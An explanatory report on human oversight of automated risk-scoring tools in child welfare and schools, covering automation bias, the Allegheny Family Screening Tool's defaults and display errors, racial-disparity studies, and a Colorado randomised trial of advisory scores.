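# Human oversight of automated early-warning systems in child welfare and education

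## What an automated warning is and what a human check can do

An early-warning system in child welfare or education is software that marks children, pupils or families as at risk before any person has judged the case. It uses records an authority already holds, such as school attendance or past reports of neglect, or live data such as the text pupils type on a school laptop. The mark, called an alert or flag, may be a number, a colour or a message. A person then decides what to do. Human oversight means the arrangements that give this person the information, time and authority to check, change or stop what follows from the alert.

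Agencies adopted these systems largely because they have more cases than their staff can handle. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that child protection agencies in the United States sort about four million calls a year, concerning a tenth of the country's children. Workers cannot visit every family, and they often have only minutes to choose which ones to investigate. The American Civil Liberties Union counted 26 states that had considered predictive analytics for child welfare by 2021, as cited in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis* (2023). Schools use similar tools to predict which pupils will fail a course or drop out.

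### From records to an alert

The simplest systems apply a rule. A school might flag every pupil whose grade average falls below a fixed level, and anyone with the grades can check the flag by hand. A predictive risk model replaces the rule with weights that a computer has fitted to past cases with recorded outcomes.

One such model, in a large Colorado county, estimates the chance that a reported child will enter foster care within two years. The Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland developed it and fitted it to roughly 500,000 records of reported children from 2010 to 2014. The model multiplies each fact about a household (x) by a weight (b) and adds the results: z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and so on, through several hundred candidate facts. The fitting method, called LASSO, sets the weights of the less useful facts to zero. The formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into a probability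 between 0 and 1. The software then sorts the probabilities into twenty bands, and the worker sees a risk score from 1 to 20.

That score is a rank, which makes it easy to misread. In this county, a child with a score of 1 had less than a 0.5% chance of removal, a child with 15 had a 14% chance and a child with 20 had a 48% chance. Someone who read 15 out of 20 as a 75% chance would overestimate the risk about fivefold. The screen also showed the percentage, but Grimon and Mills found that staff seem to have discussed only the score. The chance of removal at the top score can also differ between places. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that in Douglas County, also in Colorado, a score of 20 on a similar tool went with a 35% chance of removal, so roughly two in three children with that score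 would have stayed at home.

A score becomes an alert when it reaches a threshold that somebody has chosen. In *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education*, Gillani, Eynon and colleagues (2023) ask whether a school leader should start help when a pupil has a 20%, 51% or 90% chance of dropping out, and they found no standard answer. A lower threshold catches more of the pupils who need help but also flags more who do not. Data cannot settle which mistake is worse, so the school has to judge that for itself and also consider how many cases its staff can handle.

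### Predicting what officials do

Many child-welfare models predict something that an authority does or records, most often the removal of a child from home, rather than harm itself. This is because much abuse goes unseen, while agencies record each removal and its date. Grimon and Mills give roughly this reason for the choice in Colorado, noting that officials have some discretion over foster care, but a placement is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's records. They also compared the scores with hospital records that the developers never had. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds that researchers associate with maltreatment, so the score does carry information about harm.

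The outcome a model is trained to predict may capture only part of what people care about. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, call this difference the "construct gap". A hotline worker wants to know whether a child is at risk, but a model trained on removals predicts removal, and many risks call for help that keeps the family together. They found reports that call workers treated as high risk but that such a model did not flag. They also warn that staff who see these scores every day may come to prioritise cases likely to end in removal over families whom a lighter intervention would help.

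One way past decisions get into the model is through the outcome data. An agency normally learns whether a report leads to removal only if someone chose to investigate it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) used 83,311 reports from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, but had removal outcomes only for those that staff had screened in (sent for investigation). If workers always closed a certain kind of report without investigating, the data cannot show what would have happened to those children.

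The other route is through the model's inputs. Most of the Colorado model's predictive power came from the household's earlier contact with the agency. Suppose two families treat their children alike, but one depends on clinics and benefit offices whose staff report more readily. That family is reported more often, so it gets a higher score at the next call. If workers follow the score, the family is also investigated more often, which creates more occasions for a removal, and any removal goes into the data for the next version of the model. *A Computational Social Science Approach to Understanding Predictors of Chafee Service Receipt* (2021) summarises critics who say this happens to families of colour and families on public benefits. Leaving race out of the inputs, as the Colorado developers did, does not break this feedback loop. The loop's strength will differ between agencies, and the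 hospital data count against the view that the scores measure only surveillance.

Warning systems in schools are somewhat better placed, because the outcome they predict, such as failing a course, is close to what a school wants to prevent. Their inputs can still include records of official acts, such as disciplinary actions. Gillani and colleagues add that a model finds correlations, so a flag based on poverty, earlier grades and past punishments does not identify a cause that a school leader could address.

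### Advice, default or trigger

An alert may serve as advice, which staff are free to ignore. In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, supervisors saw a score alongside the ordinary case records and still made the decisions themselves. Advice can still have large effects. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in the county. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and reduced later reports of maltreatment.

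Elsewhere, the alert sets a default, a decision that stands unless a person changes it. Allegheny County's hotline labels its highest-scoring reports for investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close one. Workers therefore have to persuade the supervisor if they disagree with the label, but don't have to explain why they agree with it.

An alert can also trigger an action by itself. For example, a low mark can send a text message to a parent, or a camera alarm can go straight to the police. Any human check then comes after the first consequence. The stakes depend on the action as much as on the model. *AI Mismatches* (2025) contrasts Allegheny's hotline score with a second model in the same county, which helps sort families for offers of early support. A mistaken offer of help does a family much less harm than a mistaken investigation.

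### What a reviewer can repair

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 children, 200 will suffer the outcome, a base rate of 2%. The system flags 500 children, including 100 of those 200. The other 400 flags are false positives. A reviewer then reads all 500 files and dismisses 280 of the false positives and, by mistake, 20 of the true positives.

| | Alerts left standing | Children among them who will suffer the outcome | Precision (share of alerts that are right) | Share of the 200 reached |
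|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 500 | 100 | 20% | 50% |
| After review | 200 | 80 | 40% | 40% |
| After dropping 300 alerts by lot | 200 | 40 | 20% | 20% |

This reviewer does well: precision doubles, 280 families are spared a needless intervention, and the 200 remaining alerts include twice as many at-risk children as a random cut would have left. But the share of at-risk children reached falls from 50% to 40%, and a reviewer who can only dismiss alerts cannot raise it. Nobody opens the 9,500 unflagged files, which include those of 100 at-risk children, about one in 95.

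The low precision at the start comes mostly from the base rate. The system wrongly flagged about 4% of the 9,800 children who were not at risk, and a small error rate in such a large group produces many false alerts. If 2,000 of the 10,000 children were at risk, about 75% of the system's alerts would be correct at the same error rates.

At a child protection hotline, a person sees every report, whatever its score, so files go unopened mainly in systems that scan a whole school or population. Nobody can count errors this neatly in practice, because a home visit may prevent the harm and make a correct alert look false.

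### Following too readily and ignoring too readily

The hypothetical reviewer correctly dismissed 70% of the false alerts and correctly upheld 80% of the true ones. Real reviewers can err by accepting false alerts or by dismissing true ones.

Automation bias is the habit of following a system's output despite available information that it is wrong, or of missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces errors of commission, such as investigating a family because of a false alert that the file contradicts, and errors of omission, such as a teacher noticing a pupil struggling but not acting because the system raised no flag.

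Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured how often people miss a danger that software fails to flag and how often they act on a false alarm. They gave 120 medical students nine prescribing tasks, each containing one dangerous prescription. Without alerts, the students missed it in 49% of tasks. With correct alerts, they missed it in 8%. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead, they missed it in 78%. They withheld the safe drug in 64% of tasks after a false alarm, against 7% with no alerts. The researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and had given them a drug reference to check. Some of the extra misses may have occurred because the false alarm distracted students from the dangerous drug, since the faulty software always gave a false alarm when it missed a real danger.

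Experience gives people some protection against wrong automated suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

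The conditions that make automation bias more likely are only partly clear. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and point to output that is hard to verify, heavy mental load, limited expertise and trust built on past reliability. The last of these complicates efforts to improve a system, because people make more such errors with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies, according to an earlier review quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that the evidence on time pressure is mixed. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor harder tasks made any difference.

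It also matters whether the reviewer has seen the contrary evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) separates a weak form of the bias, in which people never consult evidence they could easily check, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. A fuller case file might correct the weak form but would do little about the strong one, which is one reason to try remedies such as recording the reviewer's own judgement before showing the alert.

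Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means discounting a system's output even where it is more accurate than unaided judgement. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain that aversion grows when people see the system repeat a mistake, and when they have no control over it or cannot see how it works. They note that studies of automation bias mostly concern diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the truth on the spot, while studies of aversion mostly concern forecasts of what people will do, where every method makes visible mistakes. A removal score is a forecast, whereas a camera alert for a weapon is closer to a diagnosis, so over-reliance may be the bigger worry with the alert.

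Other research also suggests that aversion to algorithms is likely in child protection. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, found that people favoured AI only where they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred the human, by half a standard deviation. In a laboratory experiment, *When it really matters* (2026) found that people were less willing to use a visibly better algorithm when the decision was especially important.

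The same person can show both faults. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment on decisions about teachers' contracts, in which participants were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when the name was Dutch. An overall rate of agreement with the system would not show this difference.

A worker may override the system, meaning depart from its recommendation or default, for reasons other than aversion to it. The Colorado model does not use the current allegation, which the worker has just heard. Colorado law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and a low score. The law also sets a standard for abuse and neglect, and a report that does not meet it should not lead to an investigation, however high the score.

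### Who sees, who acts, who stops, who is told

A reviewer with good judgement can do little without the power to act on it. For every system, it therefore matters who sees the alert, who may act on it, who can stop it, and who is told.

These systems tend to involve the same groups of people. Teachers, doctors and police officers make many of the reports, often because the law requires it, and teachers and police may also receive alerts. Hotline staff record the allegation, and they or a screening team decide whether to investigate. An investigator visits the home and may recommend services or removal, which can involve a court. Suppliers build and maintain the software, which scores parents and children.

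Who sees an alert affects how independent the later steps are of it. In the Colorado county, the screening team had the score but investigators did not have the tool, so a high score was less likely to influence their findings. The group allowed to act on an alert is often smaller than the group that sees it. For example, a teacher who receives a flag can talk to the pupil but may not have the authority to assign a counsellor.

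Dismissing a single alert and correcting the whole system are usually powers held by different people. A supervisor can close a report, but only the agency, the supplier or perhaps a court can withdraw a faulty model. Outsiders who want a model withdrawn may lack the information to argue for it. For example, the Colorado county and its developers published the full list of candidate inputs but agreed not to disclose which ones the final model used.

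Notifying the people affected is the last step, and it sometimes does not happen. When the Colorado teams closed a report without further contact, the family often never learned that anyone had reported them. These parents cannot correct an error in the record, though the report may still count towards their score the next time someone reports them.

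## Allegheny County: a hotline score with a default that supervisors can override

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a predictive risk model at its child protection hotline since August 2016. The model, called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, helps staff decide which reports of neglect to investigate. By 2022 it was the longest-lasting tool of its kind in the United States, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). The county has opened its records to outside researchers, so the evidence on how staff use the tool is unusually detailed.

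### One report, from the call to the court

In July 2021 a researcher sat beside a hotline worker handling a report about a young couple and their one-year-old son. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a GroupLens blog post by one of Cheng's co-authors that shares its title with the paper, describes the case. A relative had phoned to say the house was filthy, the parents were using cocaine, and they had left the boy alone in the middle of the day. Official records showed past drug problems. The office had already sent someone to the home, who found a clean house, a mother who had been sober for a year, and a father who had a job but said he was using again. The hotline worker then ran the tool, which rated the report high risk, and decided to investigate.

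State law gives the county discretion over only some reports. State staff first sort each report into one of two legal categories. Reports of abuse as the statute defines it, such as bodily injury or sexual abuse, go to Child Protective Services, and the county must investigate all of them. The rest, mostly allegations of neglect, go to General Protective Services, and the county may close them without a visit. These discretionary reports made up 85% of the sample in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). The software scores both kinds, but the score does not affect the decision on an abuse report.

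The screener records the allegation and looks up everyone in the household in the county's data warehouse, which holds past child-welfare cases, arrests and much else. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that taking a call and writing it up takes 25 to 35 minutes on average. The screener can recommend closing the report, investigating it, or sending someone to look first, as happened with the young couple. Cheng and colleagues describe screeners as settling on a recommendation before they see the score, while Cheng and Chouldechova say they make it afterward.

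For each child in the home, the current model estimates the chance that a court will order a removal within two years if the county investigates, and converts it to a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score in the household, so families with more children are more likely to show a high score. At either end of the scale, the screener sees a notice that a protocol applies instead of a number. The rules below come from a 2024 review of research on the tool by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, with the approval rules as Rittenhouse and colleagues describe them.

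| Highest score in the household | Further condition | What the screener sees | Default | Departing from the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Investigate | A supervisor must approve closing the report |
| 1 to 12 | All children aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Close | Investigating needs no special approval |
| Any other case | None | The score | None | Not applicable |

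Staff need an extra approval to override the default and close a high-risk report, but not to override it and investigate a low-risk one. The procedure therefore makes it easier to add an investigation than to drop one.

Supervisors review every recommendation and sometimes override the high-risk default. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors closed the reports of 21% of the children flagged between 2016 and 2018. De-Arteaga and colleagues, using the scores staff actually saw, found that 34% of flagged cases were not investigated. The default still changes decisions. Before the launch, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have carried the flag, and afterwards 71% of those that should have carried it. In a follow-up paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues separated the effect of the flag from that of the score. Staff already tended to investigate higher-scoring reports before they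 could see any score, and that tendency was on average no stronger after the launch. The flag, however, was followed by a large rise in investigations, so the default seems to have influenced decisions more than the score did.

An investigator from a regional office then takes over and has 60 days to finish. Investigators visit the home, talk to teachers and relatives, and decide with their own supervisor whether to open a case for services. Only a court can order a removal. Of the discretionary reports that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied, 44% led to an investigation, and in 5% a child left home within three months.

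### Who knows the score

Screeners and their supervisors see the score, but investigators and caseworkers never do, much as in the Colorado county. An investigator therefore cannot tell a parent what part the tool played. The published procedure also includes no step in which anyone else tells the family its score.

Screeners normally don't learn what happens after they forward a report or close it. Rittenhouse and colleagues mention rare exceptions, when a child dies or nearly dies. A screener who has overridden the default many times therefore has little way of knowing how often those overrides were right.

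Hotline supervisors can stop individual alerts, while the county's leadership can change the system and has done so several times. The first version, used until November 2018, displayed the higher of two scores, one predicting whether the child would be removed from home and the other whether someone would report the child again. The county later dropped the model that predicted new reports because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. The second version also stopped using receipt of public assistance as an input and began using birth records. There was no low-risk protocol before November 2018. At first it covered only households where every child was over 11 and the highest score was below 10, and the county widened it in October 2019.

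### When the screen showed the wrong score

For its first two and a half years, the tool often displayed a wrong score. Some of its database queries returned zero instead of the correct value, such as the number of earlier contacts with child services, and the software calculated the score from those zeros. Most of the errors made families look safer than the correct data would have. Staff did not know about the fault. The county fixed it in February 2019 and disclosed it.

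The fault created a natural experiment that researchers could not ethically have set up, because they would have had to deliberately show hotline workers false scores about real children. De-Arteaga and colleagues took reports from August 2016 to December 2017, excluded those the county was legally required to investigate, and compared the score on the worker's screen with the correctly calculated score. If workers had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the correct score was.

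Across the whole scale, workers' decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. The investigations' results tended to support these decisions. In the same range, more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

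This is good evidence that workers did not rely blindly on the score, but weaker evidence that they can spot a faulty one. The follow-up paper showed that the errors were not random, since the researchers could partly predict their size from the facts of the case. Queries that wrongly return zero distort scores most for families with long records, and those families may well have had more worrying reports. A worker who heard an alarming call and read a long record would investigate without suspecting that the score was wrong.

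Scores that were too high are the harder test, because workers have to resist a false alarm. Staff investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Most flagged families really did score high, so the rate for mistaken flags would be expected to be lower even if the flag swayed staff. De-Arteaga and colleagues had first read the gap as a sign that staff caught some of the errors. Their follow-up compared the mistakenly flagged reports with similar reports that had correct scores and no flag. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the mistaken flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 mistakenly flagged reports, and neither result met the researchers' own standard of significance, so the findings only hint at automation bias, though they suggest that the default is the place to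 look for it.

Cheng and Chouldechova found a similar imbalance in a later, partly overlapping set of reports. Among reports with the same displayed score and similar allegations, staff were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate if the score was too low, but only about 4 points less likely if it was too high. Human review therefore gives families less protection from a score that is too high, perhaps because staff care more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit.

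De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why staff coped as well as they did with the faulty scores. Staff could still open the original records, which held the correct information, and many had learned the job before the score was introduced. Fewer staff will have that experience as people leave. Cheng and Chouldechova looked for signs of this effect among 76 screeners. Each extra point on the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for regular staff hired after the launch, compared with 0.8 for those who had worked without the tool. However, the newer staff compensated for the faulty scores about as well as their longer-serving colleagues, so the study only slightly supports the worry that oversight will weaken as experienced staff leave.

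### Two comparisons of Black and White families

Black residents make up 13.5% of the county's population, but more than half of all reports involve a Black child. Much of the argument about the tool is about whether it widens or narrows the racial gap in what happens after a report. Two studies seem to disagree, largely because they compare the same decisions with different baselines.

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of staff who had the tool with a hypothetical software-only policy, under which the county would investigate every report that scored 15 or more and close the rest. They first reported that the gap in investigation rates between Black and White children was 20 percentage points under the software-only policy and 9 under the staff's decisions. In April 2022 the county told them that the data contained errors, such as several identity numbers for one child, and sent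 a corrected set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the full analysis with the corrected data. The table gives the corrected share of children in discretionary reports whom the county investigated, or would have investigated under the software-only policy.

| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
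|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held after the correction, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. In the first paper, the software's decisions were 4.5 points more accurate than the staff's. With the corrected data, the staff's decisions were 2 points more accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is better.

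The correction also weakened the case for 15 as the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues had chosen it partly because relying on the software alone would then lead to about as many investigations as the staff's decisions did. In the corrected data, it would lead to investigations of 58% of children, well above the staff's rate, and investigating more people can by itself widen the racial gap. The follow-up by De-Arteaga and colleagues avoids this problem by holding the number of investigations constant. Under their software-only policy, 66% of reports involving a Black child and 51% of the others would have been investigated, a gap of 15 points, compared with 9 points for the staff. The finding that the software alone would produce a larger gap therefore looks sound, though how much larger depends on the policy assumed.

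Cheng and colleagues also asked 13 screeners and supervisors how they had narrowed the gap. Most said it was a side effect of looking at the whole situation. They thought the tool scored families too high for having long records with public agencies, which Black families have more often, and they read those records for context. In the case of the young couple, the worker checked the criminal and medical files only for signs of drug use and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant.

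Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not. Using 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019, they estimated an equation that in outline reads:

investigated = a + b₀ × Black + b₁ × After + b₂ × (Black × After) + controls

"Black" equals 1 if the report involves a Black child, and "After" equals 1 if it came in after the tool's launch. The gap before the launch, b₀, was 10.9 points, and the change in that gap, b₂, was a drop of 3.3 points. Among reports with the highest scores, the gap shrank by 6.0 points, about two-thirds of the earlier difference.

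This reading holds only if the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. The researchers could not use abuse reports as a comparison group to check this for screening decisions, because the county investigates every abuse report. They could use them to check removals, because abuse reports can also lead to removals but are not affected by the score. On that comparison, the gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48%, an estimate that is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. A simple before-and-after comparison gave a similar fall of 1.9 points, with much less statistical uncertainty.

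Rittenhouse's two co-authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county and still work with it, as the paper discloses. Their data and methods can be challenged like anyone else's, but an independent replication would be worth having. The closest studies to a replication report smaller figures. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a gap of about 9 points both before and after the launch, and Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures show it narrowing by 0.7 points. Those studies cover a much shorter period and calculate the gap differently, which may account for some of the difference. Rittenhouse and colleagues' own year-by-year estimates show the overall gap falling sharply in 2016 and then partly recovering. The narrowing among high-scoring reports lasted, and that result seems the most secure.

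The two studies can both be right, because a tool that would produce a wide gap by itself may still narrow the gap in the decisions of people who use it. Before the launch, staff investigated Black children with high scores about 9 percentage points more often than White children with equally high scores. The default to investigate applies to both groups, so it mostly raised the rate for White children. The gap can therefore shrink without fewer Black families being investigated, and the table above shows almost no change in their rate.

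The evidence on whether the narrowing helped children is mixed. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports that staff closed and that were followed by a child entering foster care within six months. These fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of all reports for White children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. Among the highest-scoring reports, however, investigations that led to no removal became more common. The researchers argue that these families may still have benefited from services, which is plausible, but they did not measure this.

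### The county's evaluations

The county commissioned two evaluations from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University. The first, in 2019, had mixed results. According to Cheng and colleagues, it found that accuracy improved for children whom staff sent for investigation and may have worsened slightly for children whose reports staff closed. The overall rate of investigation did not fall. The racial gap in investigations narrowed, from 9 points to 7 according to GroupLens, but the racial gap in accuracy may have grown. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the evaluation had little power to detect effects because it covered only 17 months after the launch.

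The second evaluation compared about 31,000 children from before the tool with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021, when the third version was in use. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published its own summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, in 2023. The investigation rate rose by 2 percentage points, and, as the county had wanted, more of the investigations involved high-scoring children and fewer involved low-scoring ones.

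Other results are harder to attribute to the tool. The share of investigated children whose families then had a case opened for services fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18% among abuse reports, where the score has no influence. The county accepts that other policy changes probably explain this. New reports within six months became less common for neglect cases and more common for abuse cases, which suggests that the tool had an effect, although there was no such decrease among children with the highest scores. Removals fell after neglect reports. They fell less after abuse reports, and that fall was not statistically significant. The summary presents this contrast as a sign that the tool may have helped, but a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other do not show that the two changes differ. About three-quarters of the later period overlapped with the COVID-19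 pandemic, for which the evaluators tried to adjust.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that the tool and the changes around it closed 32% of the racial gap in investigations, 92% of the gap in cases opened and all of the gap in removals. Only the 92% figure is marked as statistically significant. Even so, the summary describes "striking alignment" between studies, and the county's 2024 review states without qualification that the tool is reducing disparities. That review also relies on a draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues in which the removal gap fell by 73%. The draft figure covered only families whom the county had investigated. The published paper covers all discretionary reports and puts the reduction at 48%.

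These studies measured investigations, new reports, services and removals, not deaths or near-deaths, so they cannot support a think tank's 2026 claim of 23% fewer deaths and near-deaths.

### The case against the tool and the county's replies

Critics object first that the model uses public records, which contain more data on poorer families. One worker Cheng's team interviewed said that a poor family on welfare would score higher than a comparable family with private insurance. The model's first version used both public behavioural health records and benefits data, and the county removed only the benefits data from the second.

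The American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that does statistical work on human rights, took this further in a 2023 audit of the tool's design, arguing that choices which look technical are policy decisions. Some inputs record whether a person has ever had contact with the jail or with behavioural health services, so a parent who recovered years ago can never clear that record. They also objected to labelling a whole household by its highest score. Behavioural health records raise a legal issue too, because they can act as a proxy for disability, which is a protected characteristic under American law. The Associated Press reported in January 2023 that the Justice Department was examining the tool after complaints that it might discriminate against disabled people, but did not report any finding against the county.

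The county's main answer is that screeners had all these records before the tool existed and used them badly. According to its 2024 review, they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. The county adds that the usual alternative is a checklist workers fill in by hand, and that a comparable model in California outperformed such a checklist. Of the children the California model ranked in the top 7% for risk, 75% later entered foster care, compared with 50% of an equally large group the checklist ranked highest.

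This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the hotline was neutral before 2016, but it does not fully answer the objection. The figures on past mistakes use the tool's own score to measure risk, and the California comparison uses foster care placement, which is an official decision. If officials have been too quick to remove children from poor families, a model that predicts removals well will repeat the error and still look accurate. The county's more convincing argument is that a person reads every report and that the score never reaches the investigator or anyone else who might recommend a removal.

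Other complaints came from discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Participants told researchers that such tools widen surveillance, that the money would do more good if families received it, and that families should have a say in how agencies use the technology. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replies in its review that many of these concerns do not appear justified and that nobody had shown the participants the evidence on racial gaps. This reply partly answers the charge of bias but leaves open whether families should have a say, which better evidence on outcomes could not settle.

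Some critics, including the writer Virginia Eubanks, fear that a future county government might cut costs by letting the software decide alone. The county says it has never used the tool this way, and Rittenhouse and colleagues call comparisons with a fully automatic policy "purely theoretical" for the same reason. The results for the software alone nevertheless suggest that such a policy would roughly double the racial gap.

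The county's review cites interviews in which screeners did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted. Some reran the tool with slightly altered details to work out how it behaved. Some felt pressure to follow the recommendation or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree, and felt that managers discounted their feedback. The review acknowledges that screeners could use the tool more effectively and says more work will be done on how people and the model interact, but notes that supervisors regularly override the defaults.

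## Colorado: advisory scores tested in team meetings

Two Colorado counties have tested a score much like Allegheny's, but without a default for high-scoring reports. In both, a small team of workers looks at the score, discusses it and decides as it thinks best. Each county ran a randomised trial, and one also filmed its teams at work.

### From the hotline to a joint decision

In the large county that Grimon and Mills studied, most reports go to a team that meets the next weekday morning. Three or four teams meet each day, and a supervisor leads each one. Most teams have four to six members, drawn from a pool of about 170 workers. A member reads the allegation aloud. Others look up the family's past contact with the agency and any criminal record, while a note-taker types the main points into a shared document. The supervisor then usually opens the tool and reads out a score from 1 to 20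 for each child. The team talks until everyone agrees on whether to investigate.

In one case, the three children in a family scored 8, 2 and 1. The team noted that the family had already turned to a crisis centre and that there were no marks or bruises. It closed the report and offered voluntary help.

The score is only advice. Managers encouraged teams to look at it but did not require them to. Before the trial, managers trained workers on examples in which the score alone would be misleading because it leaves out the current allegation.

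Everyone in the meeting can see the score, and the team alone decides what to do about it. Dismissing a high score requires only the same agreement as any other decision. Investigators don't have the tool. They could find a score in the meeting notes, but Grimon and Mills heard of no investigator using one when visiting a family. The agency controls the tool and made scores available for all incoming reports when the trial ended in March 2022. The researchers describe no step at which anyone tells a family its score.

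### A trial with 4,681 children

The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. The software randomly assigned each household to have scores or not when someone first reported it, and its children kept that status in any later reports. Teams followed the same routine for households without scores, but the tool showed no number. Teams wrote down the score in about 73% of decisions where one was available, and some may have looked at it without noting it.

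The same workers therefore made decisions with and without the scores, often on the same morning. This rules out the possibility that better teams happened to get the tool. However, workers could have applied lessons from the scores to families without them, which would make the tool's measured effect too small. The researchers found no sign of this carryover, though the trial could not have detected a small amount.

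To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's decisions. They counted six kinds of visit that can point to maltreatment, but left out visits in the first 30 days after a report because an investigation might itself lead to a medical check. They put the six counts on a common scale and averaged them into a harm index. In the February 2026 version of the paper, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see a score. If the tool had no effect, the chance of finding a difference at least this large would be 4.6% (p = 0.046), and researchers usually want that chance to be below 5%.

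| Kind of hospital visit | Average number per child without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Intentional injury | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

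All six numbers fell, though none of the falls is significant on its own. Total hospital visits barely changed, so families are unlikely to have just stayed away from hospitals. The trial found no clear change in new reports or removals, but it was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

The average shift of 0.05 standard deviations is small, and much of it seems to come from a few badly harmed children. Without the tool, 1.5% of children fell in the worst 1% of the whole sample. With it, the share was about 60% lower, or around 20 fewer children. The researchers base their claim that the tool pays for itself on these 20 children. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years, and they estimate that sparing a child maltreatment saves at least $62,500 in public spending. They acknowledge that many of the children may already have been victims, which would reduce the savings.

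The 2025 version of the paper reported a 29% fall in injury admissions, compared with 21% in the newer version. The difference appears to come from the sample. The 2025 version measured hospital outcomes only for the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year, because their records covered a longer period, while the newer version counts all 4,681. The researchers' preregistered plan did not include the first-year restriction, so the 21% figure is the better one to use.

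The plan also listed the hospital outcomes without saying how to combine them, and combining them is what brings the main result's p-value below 0.05. Four other ways of combining the visits all favoured the tool, with p-values between 0.045 and 0.10. A further version, which recorded only whether a child had each kind of visit and not how many, showed a smaller fall that was well short of significance. The tool may therefore mainly reduce repeat visits.

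The random assignment also had errors. The partner running it overwrote some households' status in the first months, and the researchers had to drop 238 children. An attempt to fix this moved 80 others from the group without scores to the group with them. It also gave large groups of siblings with no listed mother a more than 50% chance of having scores. Grimon and Mills adjusted for the sibling problem and tested extreme assumptions about the 80 children. Under the least favourable assumption, the p-value for the harm index rose to 0.101.

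### The small number of Black children

According to the paper, teams without the tool investigated roughly 69% of Black children with below-average scores and 27% of other children with such scores. Teams with the tool investigated about 30% of both groups.

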